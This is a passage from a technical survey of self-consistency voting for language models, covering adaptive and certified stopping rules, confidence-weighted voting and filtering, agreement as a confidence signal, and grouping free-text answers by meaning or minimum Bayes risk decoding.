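Blend-ASC combines the two scores because the stricter one is too pessimistic with few samples, while Adaptive-Consistency's score sometimes stops improving with many. At a temperature of 0.8, Blend-ASC matched the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with 6.8 times fewer samples on average, compared with 5.9 times fewer for Adaptive-Consistency adapted to a shared budget. At a temperature of 1.0, the reductions were 3.1 and 2.6 times.

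These figures come from simulations that redrew answers from 100 stored samples per question, and they cover only questions whose most common answer was correct. In real use, the method would also draw samples for questions where the leading answers are close and a wrong one eventually comes out ahead. The method needs a batch of questions, so it does not suit someone who wants one answer immediately.

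### Certified stopping

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan developed a stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, whose error limit holds however often the program checks whether to stop. Before each sample, the program identifies the most common answer so far and the runner-up, then bets on the leader. In a simple version, the stake starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by 1.5 if the next sample gives the leader and by 0.5 if it gives the runner-up. Other answers leave the stake unchanged.

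If the two answers were equally likely, the stake would stay the same on average, and if the runner-up were more likely, it would shrink. By Ville's inequality, a positive stake that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A stake of 20 is therefore strong evidence that the leader is more likely. Eight votes in a row for the leader are enough to pass 20, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. The actual certificate can adjust the size of the bets using earlier samples.

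The certificate makes two such comparisons, one between the leader and the runner-up and one between the leader and all the remaining answers combined. This avoids testing every rival separately, but it means some clear winners cannot be certified. In List and Goodin's example, the correct answer has probability 0.35 and its rivals have 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. A plain vote over many samples almost always finds the correct answer, but it cannot be certified because the last three rivals have a combined probability of 0.45. *CITE* (2026) removes this restriction by certifying only that an answer is more likely than each rival.

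The project page for *Certified Self-Consistency* gives an approximate formula for the expected number of samples at error ε:

2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² · ln(1/ε)

At 5% error, this is about 47 samples when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, and 539 when they are 0.5 and 0.4. Both numbers are close to the bounds in the earlier table, but the probabilities no longer need to be known in advance.

Certification requires many more samples under some rules than others. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) analyses a rule that allows for any number of possible answers. At 5% error, this rule cannot stop before 53 samples, even if they all agree, so it saved no samples in experiments with a maximum of 20. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) describes a rule that can stop sooner. It uses a separate pilot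 sample to fix a candidate answer, then compares that answer's votes with the votes for all the others. Nine unanimous samples after the pilot would be enough under the paper's approximate boundary.

### Certainty about a wrong answer

None of these rules can detect whether the modal answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, 40, to the question about Henry's trip 90% of the time. The first four samples will all be 40 about two times in three, and Adaptive-Consistency will then stop with that answer and a reported probability of 0.969. It would stop just as quickly if the model gave the correct answer, 25, that often. Aggarwal and colleagues expect their method to fail wherever self-consistency fails, and *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about certificates, since the program certifies a wrong answer sooner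 when the model is more confident in it.

*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers at the end of each path, instead of only the answer it gives. This can identify the modal answer with fewer samples, but the same limit applies because the method still selects the modal answer. The probabilities may also add little information if the model is nearly certain of whichever answer it writes, as Bahuguna found for Qwen2.5-7B.

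### Abandoning weak paths early

Stopping rules reduce the number of samples, but each sample still runs to its end. With reasoning models, whose outputs can be tens of thousands of tokens long, a program can save more by abandoning some of them partway. Ren, Rosenfeld and Thompson (2026), in *Early Signals, Strong Decisions*, did this with prefix-guided sampling:

1. Generate the first 4,096 tokens of many reasoning paths in parallel.
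2. Score each prefix by the model's confidence, calculated from its next-token probabilities.
3. Complete the 30% of paths with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Combine the completed answers in a vote that gives more weight to confident paths.

For Qwen3-8B, a prefix was about 22% as long as a full output. A budget of one million tokens, enough for 54 complete paths, instead covered about 119 prefixes and 36 completed paths.

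Confidence scores calculated from a prefix only weakly predict whether the full path will be correct. On mathematics problems, the score that worked best on complete paths ranked a correct path above an incorrect one 74% of the time, but only 55% of the time when calculated from the prefix. Guessing would give 50%. Ren and colleagues argue that the prefix scores are still useful because voting amplifies small advantages. If a correct answer and a wrong one are almost equally common, discarding slightly more of the wrong paths can change which answer wins the vote.

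They tested the method on four mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond, with Qwen3-8B and a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They compared it with confidence-weighted voting that completed every path and used up to a million tokens. The method matched the accuracy of this voting with fewer tokens in 54 of 60 comparisons, and with less than half as many in 27. The largest saving was about 80%.

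The gains depended on the task. Using Qwen3-8B and a budget of a million tokens, one version of the method scored 66.17% on the CMIMC competition, against 56.33% for a plain majority vote. On GPQA Diamond, with the same model and budget, the plain vote scored 70.75%, higher than any reported prefix-guided result. The method can also lose accuracy on small budgets, because too few completed paths remain to vote. It requires access to token probabilities and the ability to continue a chosen prefix, which not every hosted service provides.

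### Counting tokens and waiting time

Voting requires processing the prompt and generating every sampled output. Forty samples of 1,000 tokens each require 40,000 output tokens, whether they run together or one after another. If the prompt is 2,000 tokens long, reading it separately for each sample adds 80,000 input tokens. Software that caches the prompt processes it once and reuses the stored results, although a hosted service may still charge a reduced rate for each reuse. Caching helps most when prompts are long and answers are short, and makes little difference when a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens in response to a short question.

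The number of samples is an accurate measure of compute only if outputs have similar lengths. Difficult questions often produce longer outputs, and adaptive rules take most of their samples on these questions. A rule that reduces the number of samples by 70% may therefore reduce the number of tokens by less than 70%.

Drawing more samples in parallel increases the waiting time much less than it increases the total compute, because the user waits only for the slowest sample. Suppose 90% of outputs take one minute and 10% take three, for an average of 1.2 minutes. Twenty samples run one after another take 24 minutes on average. In parallel, at least one of them is slow 88% of the time, so the average wait is about 2.8 minutes.

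A stopping rule can therefore save tokens but make the user wait longer. In this example, four samples drawn one at a time take 4.8 minutes on average, longer than 20 drawn in parallel. *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025) criticises existing adaptive methods for this delay. A reasonable compromise is to draw four or five samples in parallel, stop if they agree, and otherwise draw all the rest at once. If 60% of questions stop after four samples and the others use 20, the average is 10.4 samples, and no question takes more than two rounds of sampling.

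The program can also stop early without changing the result. Once the leading answer's margin exceeds the number of unfinished samples, no other answer can catch up. If 17 of 20 samples have finished, with 14 votes for the answer "25" and three for "40", the program can cancel the last three.

Running paths in parallel requires enough memory to hold all the unfinished ones, so a method that generates more text can still be faster if it uses less memory at once. On four Nvidia H200 processors, Ren and colleagues compared generating 32 complete paths per problem with generating 80 prefixes and completing 24 of them. The prefix method generated 8.1% more tokens but took 40.6 minutes instead of 58.5, because fewer long paths occupied memory at the same time.

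### Measuring a benchmark score

Estimating a model's average accuracy across questions is a different problem, because many samples on one question give a precise estimate for that question but very little information about the others. Bay and Yearick quantify this with an effective number of samples.

Score each sample 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and let s be the average accuracy over all questions. The variance of one score is s(1 − s). Two samples on the same randomly chosen question tend to succeed or fail together, because they share its difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between them, their covariance is ρs(1 − s). The sum of n scores has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

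s(1 − s) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

An average of n_eff independent scores would have a variance of s(1 − s)/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number of independent samples approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at 0.47 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, using Brown and colleagues' logs. At that value, 10 samples per question are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and 10,000 are equivalent to 2.1.

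Adding questions reduces the standard error far more efficiently than drawing more samples per question. With an average accuracy of 77%, one sample on each of 100 questions gives a standard error of 4.2 points. Drawing 10,000 samples on each, a million outputs in all, reduces it only to 2.9 points. One sample on each of 1,000 questions reduces it to 1.3 points with only 1,000 outputs.

This calculation treats the benchmark as a random selection from a larger set of questions. If the aim is only to measure accuracy on those 100 questions, for example to check whether a new prompt does better on them, differences in difficulty no longer add uncertainty. The standard error is then √(s(1 − s)(1 − ρ)/(100n)), which falls from 3.1 points with one sample per question to 1.0 with ten. Extra samples are worthwhile for that comparison, but they do not show whether the new prompt would do better on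 other questions.

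## Weighting votes and reading agreement as confidence

The votes described so far count every sample equally. A weighted vote gives each sample a score and returns the answer with the highest total:

answer = argmax over a of Σᵢ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a)

Here wᵢ is the score of sample i. If every score is 1, this is the plain majority vote. Weighting can help only if correct samples tend to have higher scores than wrong ones.

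### Where the scores come from

The simplest score is the probability of the sample's whole text, but weighting by it made the vote less accurate in the 2022 experiments. A program can instead average a measure of certainty over the sample's tokens, such as entropy, which is low when the model is certain. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, token confidence, which is the negative average log-probability of the k most likely tokens. It rises with certainty because the runner-up tokens then have very low probabilities. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, token confidence is 3.08, compared with 1.11 for probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

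Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. The program can ask for a number from 0 to 100, or it can ask whether the answer is true and read off the probability of the token "True", a score known as P(True). *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes confidence-informed self-consistency, which passes the P(True) scores through a softmax before adding them up. At a low softmax temperature, the most confident sample decides the result, and at a high one the method becomes a plain vote. According to the paper, it matches a plain vote's accuracy with over 40% fewer samples on average.

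Stated confidence can be hard to collect. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked gpt-4.1-mini for confidence ratings, but the program could read them for only 3 of 50 AIME problems, compared with 39 of 50 GPQA questions.

A trained verifier, such as the one Cobbe and colleagues built for GSM8K, is the most expensive source of scores.

### How weighting changes the winner

Suppose five samples on Henry's bike trip have these scores:

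| Sample | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.8 |

A plain vote returns 40 by three votes to two. The weighted totals are 1.2 for 40 and 1.7 for 25, so a weighted vote returns 25, the correct answer. If the model assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers, weighting could turn a correct result into a wrong one.

Small differences in score rarely change the winner. To overturn a lead of three votes to two, the minority's average score must be more than 1.5 times the majority's, and to overturn a lead of six to two, more than three times the majority's. If the scores above were 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60 for the answer 40 and 0.66 and 0.65 for 25, the totals would be 1.83 and 1.31, and 40 would still win.

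Filtering discards the low-scoring samples before the vote. Keeping only the two highest-scoring samples returns 25 with either set of scores, because filtering depends on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

### Deep Think with Confidence

Fu and colleagues combine weighting with filtering in DeepConf. They argue that average confidence over a whole reasoning path can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. DeepConf therefore averages token confidence over a sliding window, typically 2,048 tokens long, and scores a path by its least confident windows. An alternative score uses only the last 2,048 tokens. When all the paths are complete, DeepConf keeps the 10% with the highest scores and takes a weighted vote among them. A more cautious version keeps 90%.

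The online version saves tokens by stopping weak paths early:

1. Generate 16 complete paths and score each by its least confident window.
2. Set a threshold that only the top 10% of these paths reach, or the top 90% in the cautious version.
3. Generate further paths, and stop any path whose current window falls below the threshold.
4. Stop sampling when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight, or when the number of paths reaches a limit such as 512.

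Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf by generating 4,096 paths per problem with open-weight reasoning models, then repeatedly drawing 512 of them for a vote. The table shows some of the results, in percent. HMMT is a mathematics tournament for high-school students. The fourth column weights paths by their average confidence, and the last uses confidence in the final 2,048 tokens.

| Model and task | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted, all 512 | Weighted, top 10% |
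|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Across all 14 pairings of a model with a task, weighting all 512 paths changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with the plain vote. Keeping the top 10% of paths raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average. Most of that gain came from DeepSeek-8B, and the average gain for the other two models was about half a point. The choice of score is not the main reason for the difference between the two columns, because with the last column's score but 90% of the paths, accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the plain vote in 13 of the 14 pairings.

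Aggressive filtering lowered accuracy in three pairings, which Fu and colleagues attribute to models being overconfident on problems they get wrong. Each contest also has only 30 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

The online version with the 10% threshold used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than 512 complete paths. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, token use fell from 323 million to 49 million, while accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Accuracy fell in three of 12 pairings, by at most 0.9 points. The cautious version used 19% to 59% fewer tokens. These reductions are partly due to the unusually large baseline of 512 samples.

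### Adding up the probabilities of distinct paths

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to combine probabilities with votes. They treat an answer's share of the votes as an estimate of the chance that it is correct. Suppose the model gives the answer with probability p, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With n samples, the expected squared error of the estimate is

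p(1 − p)/n + (p − y)²

The estimation error, p(1 − p)/n, shrinks as the number of samples n grows, but the model error, (p − y)², stays the same. For a correct answer (y = 1) with p = 0.4 and n = 40, the estimation error is 0.006 and the model error is 0.36, so a better estimate of p would barely reduce the total. Faster estimation therefore helps most when there are few samples.

Zhou and colleagues estimate p faster by adding up the model's probabilities for the distinct paths behind each answer. Using each path only once avoids the double counting in the 2022 version of probability weighting. The probability of each sampled path is known exactly, so the remaining error comes only from paths that have not been sampled. In theory, this error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples.

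The rate can still be slow if an answer's probability is spread over many paths. In the earlier example of Henry's trip, one path to 40 had probability 0.08 and 12 others had 0.01 each, while 40 paths to 25 had 0.01 each. After ten samples, the expected total probability is 0.057 for 40 and 0.038 for 25, so this method tends to favour 40, the wrong answer. A plain vote favours 25, by four votes to two on average. After 40 samples, this method also slightly favours 25, by 0.132 to 0.117. Real reasoning paths are far less probable than these, and Zhou and colleagues show that the exponential advantage disappears when probabilities are very small.

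Their full method therefore also prunes paths. It fits two overlapping distributions to the path probabilities, one for high values and one for low, and drops the paths that more likely belong to the low group. Even so, it keeps every path with an above-average probability to avoid dropping too many.

With InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, an older mathematics model, the full method averaged 26.11% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 24.82% for a plain vote with the same 64 or 128 samples. It matched the plain vote's best accuracy with 50% to 71% fewer samples. Without pruning weak paths, it saved no samples on two of the four benchmarks, so pruning again accounted for much of the benefit.

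### Scoring the samples together

Most verifiers score each sample without information from the others. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small verifier that processes all the samples together. It receives the language model's internal state at each answer token and the share of samples that agree with each answer. A single transformer layer compares the internal states within each sample, across all samples, and among samples with equivalent answers. The verifier then outputs the probability that each answer is correct, and the program returns the answer with the highest probability.

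Kim and colleagues trained the verifier on mathematics problems with known answers. With 64 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, it scored 58.7% on AMC12, a high-school competition. The best alternative, a 7-billion-parameter verifier that scores samples separately, reached 55.2%. A version of the new verifier that was given one sample at a time did no better than a simple classifier, which suggests the gain came from comparing samples. The gains were clear and consistent only with 16 or more samples. The tests covered only mathematics and small models, and the method needs access to the model's internal states.

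In the same experiments, weighted voting, which added up the 7-billion-parameter verifier's scores for matching answers, was less accurate on every benchmark than taking the verifier's highest-scoring sample. On one problem, only one of 16 samples was correct. A simple classifier gave that sample the highest score, but its answer lost the weighted vote because no other sample shared it.

Marina and colleagues also score answers in relation to one another, but without using internal states. They trained a small ranking model on five features, including an answer's length, its vote count relative to the leading answer's, and how similar the reasoning paths behind it are. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ranker beat a plain vote over 99 samples using only 18. On MATH-500, it was only about as good as competing methods.

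### A test of 280 combinations

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared weighted voting with a plain vote on a much wider range of models and tasks. The study tested all 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks, using eight samples for each of 1,171 problems. Two of the eight models are repeats of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, so there are only six different sets of model weights.

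Six of the methods each used one score: the output of a small classifier trained on internal states, token entropy, log-probability, output length, agreement, or the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh combined all six scores using weights learned from MATH-500.

None of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote significantly after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when there are many tests. Even without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. In the 1,010 cases where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Its average gain was 0.15 points on the largest benchmark (500 problems) and 0.61 points on one with 90.

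The tests could hardly have detected gains this small. Two votes that differ on 1.5% of problems differ on only seven or eight out of 500. With 280 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/280 for any result to be significant. A two-sided sign test can't show a gain at that level unless the votes differ on at least 14 problems, and with exactly 14, weighting must win every one. Althoubi acknowledges that the tests are conservative and relies more on how rarely the answers changed. The results therefore allow for a small benefit from weighting, but not a large one with these scores and eight samples.

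### What could reconcile the results

Althoubi's results on weighting alone are consistent with those of Fu and colleagues, who also found almost no change when they weighted all 512 paths. Their large gains came from discarding 90% of the paths, and Althoubi states that the test did not include filtering.

The number of samples limits how well filtering can work. The top 10% of 512 paths is about 51, which is enough for a second vote. The top 10% of eight is less than one, so the program would just return the most confident sample. Someone drawing eight samples cannot expect DeepConf's results, whatever confidence score they use.

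DeepConf's scores also differ from most of Althoubi's: they pick out low-confidence stretches within a path, while most of Althoubi's summarise the whole output or only the answer. Some of Althoubi's scores may also measure something other than confidence. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, fewer hedging words predicted a correct answer well, but the relationship disappeared once Althoubi adjusted for output length, because harder problems led to longer outputs with more hedging. The direction of a score can also change. In the learned combination for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer tokens counted towards correctness with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on.

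Training on labelled examples may explain the gains in Kim et al. and Marina et al., but it does not guarantee a benefit. Althoubi's learned combination was no better than agreement alone at telling correct answers from wrong ones on the four benchmarks not used to fit it.

A plain vote is therefore a sensible default for small numbers of samples. Users who already draw dozens of samples and have access to token probabilities can test filtering with little extra compute by using samples saved from a pilot.

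### When every sample is wrong in the same way

Agreement among the samples can also indicate confidence, without access to token probabilities. Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it to estimate a model's uncertainty. But this fails when a model repeats the same mistake across samples.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, checking for agreement may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining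 errors.

Tan and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well different methods detect each kind of error. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a measure of disagreement among samples scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Adding a similar classifier that used a second model's internal states raised the score on self-consistent errors to 0.87.

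A second model helps because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

### Confident agreement on hard questions

Ding analysed 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 models, which are not reasoning models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course had drawn the samples, 50 per question. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond. The middle two rows use different sets of questions, but gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini without step-by-step prompting answered the same ones.

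| Model | Average agreement | Vote accuracy | Error rate when agreement is at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 76% | 40% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 82% | 52% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% |

The largest model's samples agreed with each other most often, but its answers were no more accurate than those of gpt-4.1-mini. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and a single prompt, and found the same difference in agreement even though accuracy was equal.

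A smaller check with newer models, using only ten samples per question, gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and its most common answer was wrong on 36% of those. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at that level of agreement was 20%.

Agreement between different models is also weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. In Ding's study, when gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions, about twice the rate expected by chance. This is compatible with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because their figure includes questions that the second model answered correctly, and their questions had no fixed options. Some of the shared errors in Ding's study may also come from faulty answer keys.

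### Agreement on a letter

On multiple-choice questions, samples can agree because the model favours a position in the list. Ding tested this by shuffling the options on 48 GPQA questions and drawing 50 samples for each order. The most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whatever option was there, rather than the 25% expected without a position preference. Shuffling lowered gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy from 50% to 29%, though the confidence intervals overlap.

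A simple precaution is to shuffle the options separately for each sample and count votes by content rather than position. If the model favors one position, its votes then spread across the options, which lowers agreement instead of inflating it.

Lucky guesses also limit what agreement can show on these questions. Althoubi calculates the limit for a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest. If its accuracy is a and a guess succeeds with probability c, it knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. Even a perfect signal cannot tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC is

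K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a)

Gemma-3-12B was 38.6% accurate on GPQA Diamond, where guessing scores 25%. By this formula, it answered about 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, and no signal could score above 0.735. Agreement scored 0.605, which is weak, but not as weak as it looks next to a perfect score of 1.

### Does voting make the reasoning more faithful?

Reasoning is faithful if the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether voting affects faithfulness, using four models on 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples. Mehta also asked each model for an answer without reasoning, and scored a reasoning path as faithful if its answer differed from this direct answer, on the grounds that the reasoning must then have made a difference.

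| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples (%) | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78, 90, 86 | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78, 74.3, 74.3 | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98, 99, 98 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81, 86, 83 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model and suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it generates several paths. The design does not support that explanation, because each path is a separate request that contains no information about how many others there will be, so drawing more paths should not change the average score. A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 is too large to be chance, which points to a difference in how the runs were carried out or parsed. Claude's fall in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.58), and some results must be missing, because 74.3% is not a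 possible score on 100 problems.

The score is also a poor measure of faithfulness. It counts reasoning as unfaithful when the model can solve an easy problem with or without written steps, even if every step is genuine, and it counts a path as faithful when it leads the model from a correct answer to a wrong one. Voting only selects among finished paths, so there is little reason to expect it to make any of them more faithful.

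### Turning agreement into a usable confidence estimate

Agreement is most useful for deciding where to spend effort. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples agreed reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 without raising the error rate. Low agreement can also flag questions for a person to review. Sending those questions to a larger model helps only if that model is better at them. When Ding simulated this with the GPT-4.1 models, the best accuracy was 36%, compared with 40% when gpt-4.1-mini answered every question.

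To use agreement as a probability, a user has to calibrate it, which means measuring how often answers with a given level of agreement are correct. The labelled pilot questions can serve for this too. Suppose 200 of them give these results:

| Agreement | Questions | Average agreement | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 100 | 97% | 88% |
| 60% to 89% | 60 | 75% | 65% |
| Below 60% | 40 | 45% | 35% |

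A new answer with 95% agreement then has an estimated 88% chance of being correct. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between agreement and accuracy weighted by the number of questions in each band, is 9.5 points here. With plain voting, Zhou and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 6.7 points on MATH and 20.2 on the harder OlympiadBench, so a calibration from easy questions can be misleading on difficult ones.

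A user who wants to accept high-agreement answers automatically needs many held-out questions to confirm that the error rate is very low. Even if all 100 held-out answers above the agreement threshold are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

The calibration also depends on the number of samples. If two answers each have probability 0.5, the winner of a five-sample vote has 69% agreement on average, although its true probability is 50%. Stopping rules add more bias because they end sampling when the samples happen to agree. The pilot should therefore use the same number of samples and stopping rule as the final system.

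The combined confidence score needs to be recalibrated when the model changes. Althoubi fitted the score on Gemma-3 models and applied it to Olmo-3 models. It ranked answers almost as well as a score fitted on Olmo-3, but its calibration error was 34.3 points instead of 9.7. A threshold chosen for one model could therefore accept far more wrong answers from another.

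## Combining answers that do not match word for word

Parsing and normalising are usually enough to match answers that are numbers or option letters. Essays, summaries, programs and the actions of an AI agent are harder to match, because two equivalent outputs can look quite different. The votes for the correct answer then split among its forms, and a wrong answer can win even if fewer samples contain it.

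Suppose six samples explain why the Earth has seasons:

| Sample | Answer | Votes by exact text | Votes by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Because the Earth's axis is tilted. | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Axial tilt. | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | The planet's tilt causes them. | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | The Earth spins on a slanted axis. | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | The Earth is nearer the Sun in summer. | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | The Earth is nearer the Sun in summer. | 2 | 2 |

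Counting exact matches selects the wrong answer, with two votes, but grouping the answers by meaning selects the tilt explanation by four votes to two.

Drawing more samples does not solve this problem. If the model gives the tilt explanation 60% of the time, but in 12 equally likely wordings, each wording has a probability of only 5%. A wrong answer that is always worded the same way becomes the most common answer if its probability exceeds 5%.

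### Grouping by meaning

One remedy uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, group samples as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for each sample.
2. Start with every sample in its own group. Merge the two closest groups, note the distance between them, and repeat until one group remains.
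3. Find the largest jump between successive distances, and undo every merge after it.
4. Take the largest remaining group and return the sample that is closest on average to the rest of that group.

For the six answers above, the five merge distances might be 0, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.70. The largest increase is from 0.25 to 0.70, at the last merge, so undoing that merge leaves one group of four answers and one of two.

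Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, tested a similar method on two 8-billion-parameter models. Compared with picking a sample at random, it raised accuracy by up to 17 points on MATH-500 and up to 4 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On news summaries, it raised Rouge-1, a score based on the words a summary shares with a reference, by about one point.

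Ahmed and Elafifi found even smaller gains on open-ended text. They drew up to 64 samples per prompt from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and a model judge scored the chosen answers from 1 to 10. On 120 prompts with no single correct answer, grouping raised the average score by at most 0.30 points across six sample sizes. On 200 MATH-500 problems, 32 samples raised accuracy from 59% to 67.5%, but there the program grouped only the final answers, which is close to an ordinary majority vote.

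The samples of open-ended text were too similar for any selection method to help much. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct opened all 64 answers the same way and varied only the factors it listed. On the median prompt, 97% of its samples fell into one group. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the samples more varied but lowered the score of a single answer by 0.81 points, and grouping recovered only 0.17 points.

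Grouping can also merge answers that it should keep apart. Embeddings reflect a text's form as well as its content, so "take two tablets a day" and "take ten tablets a day" may end up in the same group. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their method counts answers that share a template as similar even if their substance differs. They also warn that on questions where reasonable people disagree, it discards the minority view without telling the user.

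### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids having to decide where one group ends and another begins. It scores each sample by its average similarity to all the samples and returns the one with the highest score:

output = argmax over y of (1/m) Σᵢ G(yᵢ, y)

Here y₁ to yₘ are the samples, y is one of them, and G measures how similar two samples are. The name comes from statistics, where risk means expected loss. If the loss is −G, the sample with the lowest estimated risk has the highest average similarity.

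*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) shows that the majority vote is a special case of this rule. If G is 1 when two samples have the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the sum for a sample with answer a is Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), the number of votes for a. Dividing every sum by m does not change which is largest, so the rule returns a sample with the most common answer.

With a graded measure of similarity, answers that are worded differently can raise each other's scores. In the example about the seasons, suppose that any two tilt answers have a similarity of 0.8, the two identical distance answers have a similarity of 1, and a tilt answer and a distance answer have a similarity of 0.3. Each tilt answer scores (1 + 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3)/6 = 0.67, and each distance answer scores (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.3)/6 = 0.53, so the method returns a tilt answer.

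This scoring can also favour a vague answer. Suppose a seventh sample contains only the claim that seasons depend on how the Earth moves around the Sun, and has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the other six. It scores (1 + 6 × 0.7)/7 = 0.74, while the tilt answers now score 0.67. The vague answer is selected because it is fairly similar to every other sample, even though none of them gave the same answer.

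Other weaknesses depend on the similarity measure. Bertsch and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, led to short outputs. Using COMET, a measure based on a neural network, led to more errors in names and numbers because COMET was not sensitive enough to them. The method also tends to improve scores on the measure it uses more than it improves quality as judged by people.

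The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of samples, and 30 samples form 435 pairs. Comparing them all takes little compute with embeddings, but a lot if each comparison requires a language model call. A system can instead compare a few promising candidates with a larger and more representative set of samples.

### Grouping programs by behaviour

Programs can look very different and still do the same thing, but a computer can run them and compare their outputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how AlphaCode, an early DeepMind system for programming contests, used this to choose ten submissions per problem from as many as a million samples:

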